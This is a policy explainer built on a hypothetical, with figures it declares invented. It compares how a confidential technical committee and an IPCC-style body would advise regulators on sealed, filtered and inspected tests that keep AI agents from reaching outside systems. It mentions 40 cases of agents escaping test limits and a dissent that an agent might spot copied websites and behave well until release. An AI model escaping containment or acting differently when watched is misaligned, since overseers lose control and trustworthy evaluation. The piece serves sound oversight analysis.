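
The following example and its figures are invented. Suppose the European Commission and regulators from four other countries ask a technical committee how developers can stop AI agents from reaching outside systems during tests. They want to know within six months what each measure would cost and how soon developers could adopt it.

The committee has 18 members, including security engineers from three rival developers, two cloud companies, a bank and an insurer. Developers give it confidential records of 40 cases in which agents got past the limits of a test. For each case, the members work out whether a given measure would have stopped the agent.

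| Option | Feasibility | Yearly cost to a large developer | Past cases it would have stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed tests, with copies of websites and no internet connection | 6 months, but unsuitable for tests that need live websites | $40 million | 36 of 40 |
| Filtered tests, with access to approved sites only and staff ready to stop the test | 3 months | $12 million | 26 of 40 |
| Outside inspection of the test system before each major test | 18 months, because there are too few inspectors | $5 million | 18 of 40 |

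Filtering and inspection together would have stopped 33 cases, counting only once the 11 that both would have stopped, at a cost of $17 million. That is three fewer than sealed testing would have stopped, for less than half the money. One regulator might require filtering at once and add inspections when there are enough inspectors. Another might think three more escapes are too many and pay for sealed tests, but the committee does not recommend either approach.

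The assessment explains what could make the numbers wrong. Developers may not have noticed every escape, and a more capable agent could find a route that no earlier agent used. Two members dissent on sealed tests because they think an agent might recognise the copied websites as fakes and behave well until its developer releases it.

An IPCC-style body would answer the same question from published research. It could hardly use the 40 confidential records, because reviewers must be able to check a report's sources. An invented finding from the government-approved summary might read: "Limiting agents' access to networks can reduce unintended actions (high confidence), but costs and effects vary between systems and countries." The report could also compare costs across many studies, as Working Group III does for ways of cutting emissions. It would probably arrive years later, when the agents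 it described were long out of date.

The slower answer would have some advantages. Every government would have accepted the finding that agents sometimes escape, so none could easily deny it later. Its writers could also address larger questions, such as whether companies should keep building these agents. The regulators asked only how to test them safely, which assumes that companies will.
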